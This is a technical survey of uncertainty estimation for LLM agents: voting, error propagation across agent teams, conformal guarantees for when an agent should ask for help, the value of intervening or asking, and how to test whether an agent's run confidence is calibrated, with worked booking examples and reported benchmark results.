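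The most important condition is that the right answer must be the most likely one at every step. Repeated samples from a model are independent for a given question, but some questions are harder than others. With k = 3, a single move at 60% accuracy would limit the chance of a flawless run to 77%. If accuracy on that move were 40%, voting would lower the chance of getting it right to 23%.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for moves that the model repeatedly gets wrong by running it twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Replies that were very long or badly formatted often contained errors, so the software discarded them and sampled again, which reduced the number of moves with repeated errors. This filter wouldn't catch a consistent misreading of "next Friday", because those replies would be short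 and tidy.

### Doubt passed from agent to agent

In many teams, agents build on each other's messages instead of voting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, represent such a run as a graph, with an arrow from each message to every later message that used it. In August 2026, they proposed this formula for the chance that message v is wrong:

rᵥ = 1 − (1 − uᵥ) × ∏(1 − αₚᵥrₚ)

Here uᵥ is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, which PropUQ-MAS estimates from the agent's stated confidence or token probabilities. The product covers every message p that the agent used. For each one, rₚ is the chance that p is wrong, and αₚᵥ is the chance that the agent accepts p if it is wrong. The agent reports how far it accepted each message, and the software uses this score as α. The agent's own message is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong message.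 The calculation needs only earlier messages, so it can run while the team is still working.

In one of their examples, three agents calculate how many hours each of four painters worked. Two wrongly divide the answer by four. An agent that summarises the results follows them, with acceptance scores of 0.9 for each and 0.3 for the agent that was right. The summariser puts its own uncertainty at only 0.10, but the formula gives

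1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.469

Multiplying the messages' chances of being correct assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting a figure wrong and sends it to two others, who both copy it to a fourth. If no agent adds a new error, the fourth also has a 10% chance of being wrong. The formula gives 1 − 0.9² = 19% because it counts the same error twice. Double counting overstates the uncertainty here, whereas counting a shared estimate twice in a tracker understates it.

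The formula also doesn't account for agreement, so an extra message can only raise rᵥ, even if it independently confirms the others. For ten accepted messages, each with a 10% chance of error, the formula gives a 65% chance of failure, although a majority of ten independent messages would very rarely be wrong. The formula suits an agent that needs every message to be right, but not one that compares them.

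Liu and colleagues tested how well these scores rank right and wrong answers on mathematics, medical and programming questions. These tests did not measure calibration. Each team had four agents and used small open-weight models. With Qwen3-8B, the final agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.565 over three benchmarks and three team structures. PropUQ-MAS raised this to 0.664. Setting every α to 1 gave 0.653, so most of the gain came from including the earlier agents' uncertainty. The acceptance scores still helped predict whether an agent would repeat an error from an earlier message. Agents repeated the error 5% of the time when their score was in the lowest range and 97% of the time when it was in the highest.

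### Lost and damaged messages

A correct message can also be altered or lost before it reaches the next agent. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents working on 100 web, office and programming tasks. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. This rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the rest could still look like a normal message. Some of these failures had the right final answer but lacked the evidence that the task required.

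Zhou and colleagues compared three team structures. In a sequential team, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to a decision-maker. A flat team adds a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker. In a hierarchical team, one supervisor assigns the work and checks the evidence. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

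The size of that gap depends on where the faults occurred. Five of the six fault types in the main test affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and only the flat team has a second route for that evidence. When the worker's instructions were lost instead, the flat team's success rate was within half a percentage point of the others'. The second route also helped less when evidence was incomplete or altered than when messages were lost. About half of the flat teams' remaining failures were silent, compared with less than a fifth of the other teams'.

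In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues added protection that resubmitted lost actions, checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. They then made the same fault affect more of the routes. Each cell gives the number of successes in 18 runs, without and with protection:

| Evidence affected | Sequential team | Flat team |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
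| First delivery and replacements | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
| Every route | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Checking the evidence could reveal that something was missing, but the team could recover only if it received a good copy through a route the fault had not affected.

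## Guarantees over a sequence, and when to stop or ask

When several models might share a mistake, an agent can still ask a person. Asking at every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so its operators may want a rule that lets it ask only when necessary but still guarantees that, say, 95% of runs succeed. *Conformal prediction* can provide such guarantees by using held-out examples to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

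### One ambiguous date

Suppose the booking agent's model gives a confidence to each date that a customer might mean. The operators take 19 past requests for which they know the right date, and look up the confidence the model gave to that date each time. They want the sets to contain the right date 90% of the time. With N examples, they sort the confidences from highest to lowest and use the one in this position as a threshold, rounding up:

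(N + 1) × 0.9

Here that is position 18 of 19. If the two lowest confidences are 0.22 and 0.08, the threshold is 0.22. For each new request, the agent keeps every date with a confidence of at least 0.22. If it gives 0.90 to one Friday and 0.10 to the other, only the first date remains, and the agent books it. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.40, both remain, and the agent asks.

The 90% comes from counting. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the model's confidence in the right date is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right date only if that place is one of the bottom two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidences to be calibrated. A poor model also reaches 90%, but with larger sets and more questions.

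The guarantee holds on average over all requests. If four-fifths of requests are plain and the sets always contain the right date for them, the sets could miss it in half of the ambiguous requests and still reach 90%.

### Splitting the error budget

The counting argument requires old and new cases to be interchangeable, and the steps of a run are not. If the agent picks the wrong date at the start, it sees fares and seats for the wrong day at every later step. Operators can avoid this problem by comparing step 5 of a new run only with step 5 of earlier runs, provided the agent behaved the same way when they collected those runs.

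A guarantee for a whole run has to combine the guarantees for its separate steps. If at most 5% of 20-step runs may contain a miss, the union bound allows a miss rate of 5%/20 = 0.25% per step, so each step's set must contain the right action 99.75% of the time. If misses were independent, the requirement would be 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%. The union bound doesn't assume independence, and its requirement here is only slightly stricter. Both requirements are stricter than necessary if misses cluster in the same runs, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out.

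The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to 5%. The operators could allow 3.1% for the date, which is the hardest step, and 0.1% for each of the other 19 steps. They have to choose the split before they see the calibration scores, because picking whichever split gives the smallest sets would undermine the guarantee.

Guaranteeing 99.75% at every step still takes many calibration runs. If the formula gives a position greater than N, no threshold is usable and the set must include every option. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states this rule. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 calibration runs, a 99.75% guarantee needs 399, and a step with an error allowance of only 0.1% needs 999. With exactly 399 runs, the threshold is the lowest confidence the model gave to any right action, so one odd or mislabelled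 example determines it. If that confidence is 0.01, the agent has to keep every action with a confidence of at least 1%, and it will ask for help at most steps.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids splitting the budget by giving each whole run a single score. In its method, KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next actions for a robot, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model's probabilities for the letters labelling the five options serve as its confidences. People label the right action at every step of each calibration run, and the run's score is the lowest confidence the model gave to a right action. A run with confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in the right actions scores 0.4. The threshold comes from these scores as in the date example.

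On a new task, the robot applies this threshold at every step. It acts if only one option passes and otherwise asks a person to choose. If the right action passes at the weakest step of a run, it also passes at every other step. The chosen share of runs will therefore have the right action among the options that pass at every step.

This also deals with the changing inputs. The calibration examples show what the robot sees after correct actions. If the help is correct, a new run also contains only correct actions until a set first leaves out the right one, and by then the run has already failed.

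Calibrating on whole runs saves a lot of data, since 19 runs are enough for a 95% guarantee at any length, but it doesn't necessarily make the sets smaller. If 20 steps are independent and equally difficult, the weakest step passes in 95% of runs only if each step passes 99.74% of the time, so the threshold is about as low as under the union bound. The sets become smaller if the weak steps cluster in the same runs.

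Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples and aimed above the target, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. By their formula, a target of 85% means aiming for about 89%. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours.

In a test with a real robot arm, KnowNo used PaLM 2-L, a model from 2023, to sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. The target was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a cutoff, which the researchers tuned to give the same share of correct plans in simulation. Each of the two methods had 50 trials:

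| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Runs with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target and asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it still needed a person in 92% of runs to complete three-quarters of the tasks.

In a second test, in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the text describing the scene is accurate, and that the person answers correctly. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the plans still met the target, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

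Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps the weakest-step score but fine-tunes the model to push wrong options below the threshold whenever the right one is above it. In simulated tasks, this led to fewer requests for help than ordinary fine-tuning. Before calibration, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adjusts the model's probabilities by separating what the user might want from which actions would achieve it. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses complete runs to test each possible threshold for asking. It measures risk by whether the task succeeds, so it can include movement failures that KnowNo leaves out.

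### Keeping clear of pedestrians

Conformal prediction can also put a margin around a forecast. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used it to steer a simulated robot around people. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be at each future time step, and the planner keeps the robot outside a circle around each predicted position. The radius comes from the network's errors on earlier recordings. One test split a 5% error budget across 20 time steps and used 2,000 calibration recordings, so each radius was the fifth-largest error for its time step. The robot planned again at every step. If it can always find a path outside the circles, the chance that it ever comes too close to someone is at most 5%.

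The circles were larger than the 95% guarantee required. The pedestrians stayed inside them at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test recordings (99.6%). The union bound probably explains some of the difference, because someone who has left the predicted path at one step is likely to still be off it at the next.

In a longer test, a simulated car crossed a busy junction, planning 60 times per run, and broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem doesn't fully cover the system they tested, though they take this result as confirmation of it. They had only 1,500 calibration recordings, so they divided the 5% by 30 steps instead of 60. By the union bound, that allows failures in up to 10% of 60-step runs. For each distance into the future, they also used the smallest radius they had calculated at any point in the run, which weakens the guarantee further.

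The method assumes that pedestrians ignore the robot, but people may stop or hurry when a car edges forward, and recordings of how they moved around a different car then no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) updates the robot's policy in rounds and adjusts the margins for how strongly each change could affect people's paths. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between calibrating and adapting the controller, which raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents.

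Other changes can break the guarantee. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures. The miss rate stayed near 5% when the mix of failure types changed, but rose sharply when the new failures included a type absent from the calibration data. The guarantee therefore gives operators little protection against types of failure they have never recorded.

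### Equal risk, different decisions

Some robot monitors use conformal thresholds to decide when to stop. *SAFE* sets a threshold for each moment of a run so that at most a chosen share of successful runs ever triggers an alarm. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) does the same with predictions of success. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also doesn't establish whether stopping would help.

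KnowNo has a similar gap, because it doesn't account for how much a wrong choice would matter. A robot using it asks for help whenever two options pass the threshold, whether it is choosing between two clean mugs or between a plastic bowl and a metal one for the microwave.

Suppose two office agents each have a 20% chance of getting the next action wrong. One is about to open a file, and opening the wrong one would waste £1 of time. The other is about to email a contract, and sending it to the wrong person would cost £500. A colleague can check either action for £5 and will always catch a mistake.

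| Next action | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | £0.20 | £5 | −£4.80 |
| Email a contract | £100 | £5 | £95 |

The last column is the *intervention advantage*, the expected gain from intervening now over continuing:

A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is the history of the run so far, and U is the net value of the outcome. The file and the email carry the same risk, so no risk threshold handles both correctly. A rule that checks whenever the risk exceeds 10% checks the file unnecessarily, and one with a 30% threshold lets the email go out unchecked.

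The timing of a check also matters. Once the contract has gone to the wrong person, the risk of failure is close to 100%, but a check can't undo the email. Lin and colleagues, who use the same contrast between a file and an email, treat when to hand over as a stopping problem. Waiting may reveal whether the agent needs help, but it may also allow an irreversible action. They note that a threshold on risk is the right rule in one special case, where the only alternative to continuing is to give up for a fixed payoff.

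Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured how much this matters on ALFWorld in *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), using agents based on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: continuing, handing over to an expert planner, and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Calibration couldn't separate these two groups. Rescaling the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because it left the cases in the same order of confidence.

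The monitor did better when it was trained to predict the value of handing over instead of predicting failure. With the same inputs and the same type of model, the average loss compared with the best action fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success scores 1 and failure scores −1.

They then tested a controller on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called:

| Rule | Runs handed over | Success rate |
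|---|---|---|
| Hand over when predicted risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on the results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The trained controller did better with fewer handovers, but its average score was only 0.03 higher than if the agents had quit every task immediately. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of better handovers from the benefit of quitting hopeless tasks sooner. The gains were small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the only help was having the same model check its own answer. Training such a controller also requires tasks that researchers can restart partway through.

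### When an intervention does harm

In the email example, a check could only help. Interrupting a real agent can derail a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

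pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

A small language model trained to predict failures reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, every version of this intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate, from 64% to 38.5% or less. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by only zero to four percentage points on the same questions, so the harm from acting on accurate failure predictions can vary widely between agents.

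Intervention helped a little where the agent nearly always failed. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89.3% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The formula predicts a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of this size before any deployment. However, at a 10.7% success rate, 50 tasks yield only about five successes, so even a rough estimate of d requires repeated runs.

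### The value of a question

Suppose the booking agent assigns a 70% probability to the customer meaning the nearer Friday. A ticket for the wrong day costs £100. Asking the customer always gives the right answer, but the delay and annoyance cost £10. For £1, the agent can instead check the customer's calendar, which points to the right Friday 90% of the time, or the customer's past trips, which point to it 60% of the time.

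| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Book the nearer Friday | £30 |
| Look at past trips, then book | £31 |
| Look at the calendar, then book | £11 |
| Ask the customer | £10 |
| Look at the calendar, and ask only if it points to the later Friday | £7.40 |

The past trips give some evidence about which Friday the customer means, but checking them wastes £1 because the result can't change what the agent does. If the trips point to the later Friday, the chance that the customer means the nearer one falls from 70% to 61%, so the agent would still book the nearer one. If the agent can also ask the customer, asking is still the better choice, because booking without asking carries at least a 22% risk of a mistake whichever Friday the trips point to.

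Checking the calendar can change whether the agent should ask. If the calendar points to the nearer Friday, the risk of a mistake drops to 4.5%, an expected cost of £4.50, and asking is no longer worthwhile. If it points to the later one, the risk is 21%, and the agent should ask. On average, the best plan costs £1 for the calendar, £3 for the remaining mistakes and £3.40 for the questions.

Under a simple rule from *CAPTURE* (2026), the agent should ask if its chance of error exceeds a cutoff, which is the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, plus the chance that the answer is wrong. Here the cutoff is £10/£100 = 10%, or 15% if customers gave a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the airline changed tickets for £3, even a 30% risk would cost only 90p on average, and the agent should book without checking anything.

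Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each, and imagines the possible answers to a question. The net value of the question is

(expected value of acting after the answer) − (expected value of acting now) − (cost of asking)

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. The planner in a self-driving car can likewise use expected planning gain to decide whether to call the cloud. Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The untuned rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

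Under their rule, the agent looks only one question ahead. In the booking example, it would calculate a net value of £20 for asking the customer and £19 for looking at the calendar, so it would ask at once and miss the £7.40 plan. The rule also relies on the agent's own probabilities. If the agent were 99% sure of the nearer Friday when the true probability was 70%, it would value the customer's answer at £1, decline to pay £10 for it, and book without asking.

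## Testing whether an agent's confidence can be trusted

An agent that is wrongly 99% sure of a date won't ask about it, however good its rule for asking. Before relying on run confidence, operators can test it on finished runs with known outcomes:

1. Fix the checkpoints in advance, for example every step or every fifth step, and record the agent's run confidence at each one.
2. When a run ends, score every recorded confidence against the final outcome.
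3. Calculate the calibration error, Brier score and AUROC for all checkpoints together, and then for each step separately.
4. Do the same for a forecast that uses only the step number.
5. Work out the margins of error by resampling whole runs.

### Errors that cancel

Lin and colleagues call the pooled calibration error *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE. It is the ordinary ECE, except that each run contributes several confidence figures, all scored against the same outcome:

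TC-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − success rate in bin b|

Here n is the number of checkpoints in all the runs, and n_b is the number with a confidence in bin b. Alongside it they report the *signed gap* at each step:

g(t) = average confidence at step t − success rate of the runs that reached step t

A positive gap means overconfidence. Keeping the sign matters because errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose the booking agent has checkpoints at steps 1 and 5 and always gives a run confidence of 60%. Of 100 bookings, 50 finish successfully before step 5. The other 50 reach step 5, and 20 of them succeed.

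| Checkpoint | Bookings | Confidence | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 60% | 70% | −0.10 |
| Step 5 | 50 | 60% | 40% | +0.20 |
| Both together | 150 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The TC-ECE is zero, but an operator deciding at step 5 whether to let a booking continue would rely on a figure 20 points too high. Pooling also gives long runs more influence, because they have more checkpoints. If every booking had the same total weight, the error would be 0.10.

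Checkpoints from the same run share an outcome, so they aren't independent evidence. Suppose 100 runs have 50 checkpoints each and half the runs succeed. Treating the 5,000 checkpoints as independent would give the success rate a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, when the true margin is about 10. A bootstrap can estimate the margin correctly if it randomly draws whole runs, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. If several runs are of the same task, it should draw whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together.

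Any forecast fitted to the data also needs refitting in every resample. When Lin and colleagues did this for a recalibrated forecast, the 95% interval for its TC-ECE widened from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

### From underconfident to overconfident

Lin and colleagues first ran this test on 300 questions from HotpotQA. The agent, based on the 2024 open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could look up articles and had at most six steps to answer. It got 65.7% of the questions right, and its stated run confidence had a TC-ECE of 0.125. The results by step look quite different:

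| Step | Runs | Success rate | Stated confidence | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 65.7% | 49.0% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 65.9% | 63.4% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 68.0% | 84.2% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 34.5% | 62.4% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 27.6% | 55.9% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 13.3% | 45.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

Over all 954 checkpoints, the average confidence was only about one percentage point above the average success rate. But the agent was too cautious at the start and far too confident from step 3 onwards. Most runs ended at step 3, and those that went on were usually in trouble. The agent lowered its confidence at step 4, but by much less than the success rate dropped.

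The last column shows the results after Lin and colleagues recalibrated the confidence with a single correction for all steps. The gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew, even though TC-ECE fell to a seemingly excellent 0.028. One correction can't fix this because a confidence of 0.6 means something different at step 1 than at step 5.

The last two rows contain few runs, so a test that dropped small groups would have removed the largest gaps. Grouping steps gives a more reliable result, with a gap of −0.096 over the first two steps and +0.286 from step 4 onwards. The 95% interval for the difference between these two gaps was 0.248 to 0.505.

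Reporting the worst step's calibration error would have been less informative. The agent's worst step had 2.3 times its pooled error, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have a ratio of 2.2, because small groups show some error by chance.

Lin and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026 to check whether the result was due to using an old model. The newer model was more accurate, at 71.7%, but worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early in the run and 0.608 late. The late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints, however, and has an interval of 0.333 to 0.843.

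### Worse than counting steps

On ALFWorld, the simulated household with a 50-step limit, an operator would have done better to ignore the agent's stated run confidence and count its steps. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the step number alone and compared it with three forecasts based on the agent's confidence:

| Forecast | Qwen3.5-9B, TC-ECE | Qwen3.5-9B, Brier | Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, TC-ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, Brier | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC |
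|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated run confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 | under 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The step number is a strong predictor of whether a run succeeds here because successful runs end early, while failing ones tend to continue to the step limit. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of chore, compared with 46 steps and 13.5% on the hardest.

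Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its confidence was usually higher in runs that went on to fail. The signed gaps suggest this happened because its stated confidence rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to more than 83% in the last ten, when nearly all the runs still going were about to fail. Qwen3.5-9B's gap also rose, from −0.117 to +0.420.

Neither model's confidence gave much warning of its mistakes. At the first wrong step of a run, both stated an average confidence of about 85% in their chosen action. In about 60% of these runs, the agent got back to a position as good as the one before the error, but only 8% to 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage.

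Late in the runs, both models' run confidence was far too high, but their step confidence was too low throughout. A good result for one therefore doesn't show that the other can be trusted.

Multiplying the step confidences ranked runs much better than the stated run confidence did, but the product may mostly reflect the number of steps, since it shrinks with each one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this by replacing each step's confidence with a random number before multiplying, so that any success at detecting failures must come from run length. The effect of run length was small on REAL, one of the study's benchmarks, and larger on others.

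Stated confidence is sometimes a better forecast than the step number. On HotpotQA, the 32B model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591 and the step number 0.562, a difference too small to be sure of. Gemini's confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which did no better than chance because nearly all of Gemini's runs were short. Operators therefore have to compare the two on their own tasks.

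### Final length, flat forecasts and stopped runs

A forecast based on the step number is a fair baseline because a monitor knows the step number during the run. Including the run's final length would make the comparison unfair, since the length is known only once the run ends. In the HotpotQA test, 77% of the runs that ended at step 3 succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached step 6. Giving the baseline forecast the final length raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

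A test can also reveal a run's final length without the researchers noticing. Many researchers measure confidence "25% of the way through" each run, which is step 3 of a 12-step run and step 10 of a 40-step run. A predictor given ten steps can infer that the run will be long. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure monitor and found an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much of the run. Predicting from final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

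Grouping checkpoints by fraction of the run instead of by step number can reverse the sign of a result. The 32B agent on HotpotQA was underconfident at its first checkpoint but appeared overconfident in the first quarter of the run. The first checkpoint of a three-step run comes a third of the way through, so the "first quarter" contained only the 55 runs with four or more steps, and most of those runs failed.

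Recalibration can make a forecast pass a calibration test while making it useless. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which can stretch, squeeze or flatten the confidence scale but can't reverse its order. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence on ALFWorld was in the wrong order, so the best available correction was to give every checkpoint the same confidence of about 11%, the share of checkpoints that came from successful runs. The TC-ECE fell from 0.650 to almost zero, but the forecast no longer distinguished between runs. Its Brier score was 0.098, the same as that of a constant 11% forecast.

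On HotpotQA, fitting the correction to just 25 labelled runs reduced the calibration error in about three-quarters of resamples, and fitting it to 200 did so almost always. But with either number of runs, the corrected confidence ranked no better than the original.

A monitor that stops runs changes the results used to test it. Suppose it gives 70 bookings a confidence of 0.8 and another 30 a confidence of 0.3, and both figures are correct, so 56 and 9 of them would succeed. Its true AUROC is 0.73. If it stops the 30 low-confidence bookings and the operators record them all as failures, the AUROC rises to 0.84, because the nine that would have succeeded now count as correctly predicted failures. Leaving out the 30 would lower the AUROC to 0.5, since every remaining booking has the same confidence.

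The simplest remedy is to record the monitor's output during the test without acting on it. If that is too risky, the operators can again let a random share of the doubtful bookings continue, say a third, and count each one three times.

The outcomes need checking as well. In the 25 Magentic-One runs where the software printed an answer after a content-filter crash, a confidence score would be tested against an unforeseeable event. Wang and colleagues found that in 21 of these runs, human labelers blamed an agent other than the one that had crashed.

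### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A monitor can have a high AUROC because it identifies hard tasks, because it identifies attempts that are going badly, or both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show the difference with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives every attempt the same score.

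The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

AUROC (pooled) = w × AUROC (same task) + (1 − w) × AUROC (different tasks)

The weight w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model. It is 18% in the example with two tasks, but was 0.07% in a set of 5,000 runs by one model on 500 tasks. At that weight, a monitor that improved from guessing to perfect on attempts at the same task would raise the pooled figure by 0.0003.

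With only one attempt per task, w is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that no pooled AUROC from such a test, however high, can show that a monitor recognises bad attempts. Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test has this limitation.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

| What the predictor used | All runs pooled | Same task and model |
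|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task and model, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor learned something about individual runs as they went on. The rise from the first turn to the tenth also appeared among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so it was not just the result of shorter runs dropping out of later checkpoints.

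Results were worse for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across 67,074 runs, its same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66. *EarlyEval*, the decision-tree system for ending test runs early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these tasks before the agent had acted. Across 17 models in another collection, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. The same-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

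Pooling results from different agents also distorts the score, because a predictor can score well by recognising the better agent. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached an AUROC of 0.715.

Testing within a task can mislead when researchers score each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts. They sometimes do this so that an attempt's own outcome can't leak into its score. If nine of ten attempts succeeded, each success gets a score of 8/9 and the one failure gets 9/9. The failure ranks highest, so the same-task AUROC is 0. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* notes that this happens whatever the agent does.

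### What training improved

Hathidara designed his test of outcome-grounded training to separate these effects. His *between-task* AUROC replaces every confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count. The *within-task* version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and the *depth-matched* version compares them only at the same step. The table shows his results on ALFWorld for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent and for the trained variant with the best early AUROC:

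| Comparison | Untrained | Trained | Step number only, untrained agent's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.790 | 0.499 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.897 | – |
| Within a task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.661 | – |
| Within a task, same step | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

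When all steps are included, the step number predicts better than the agent's confidence, even within a single task. In the first three steps, the step number predicts no better than chance, so the early improvement can't come from counting steps.

Most of that improvement comes from telling tasks apart. Only tasks with both a success and a failure count toward the within-task figures, so the better figures after training come from a different set of tasks. Seven tasks qualified both before and after training. On those, the early within-task AUROC fell by 0.092, with an interval from −0.262 to 0.062, which is too uncertain to establish a change in either direction.

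On TextWorld, Hathidara reports a significant within-task gain of 0.070 over the first three steps. But the trained agent's AUROC there was 0.506, and a control agent trained without the forecasting reward had an AUROC of 0.517. The training seems to have moved the agent from slightly below chance to chance.

### Which decisions each result supports

Recognising hard tasks can help operators decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs with a fixed limit of two million tokens. Trying each task in turn solved 53 tasks, while favouring those that used few tokens and that another model had found easy solved 162. The replay assumed that the average number of tokens each task would use was already known, which it would not be for new work.

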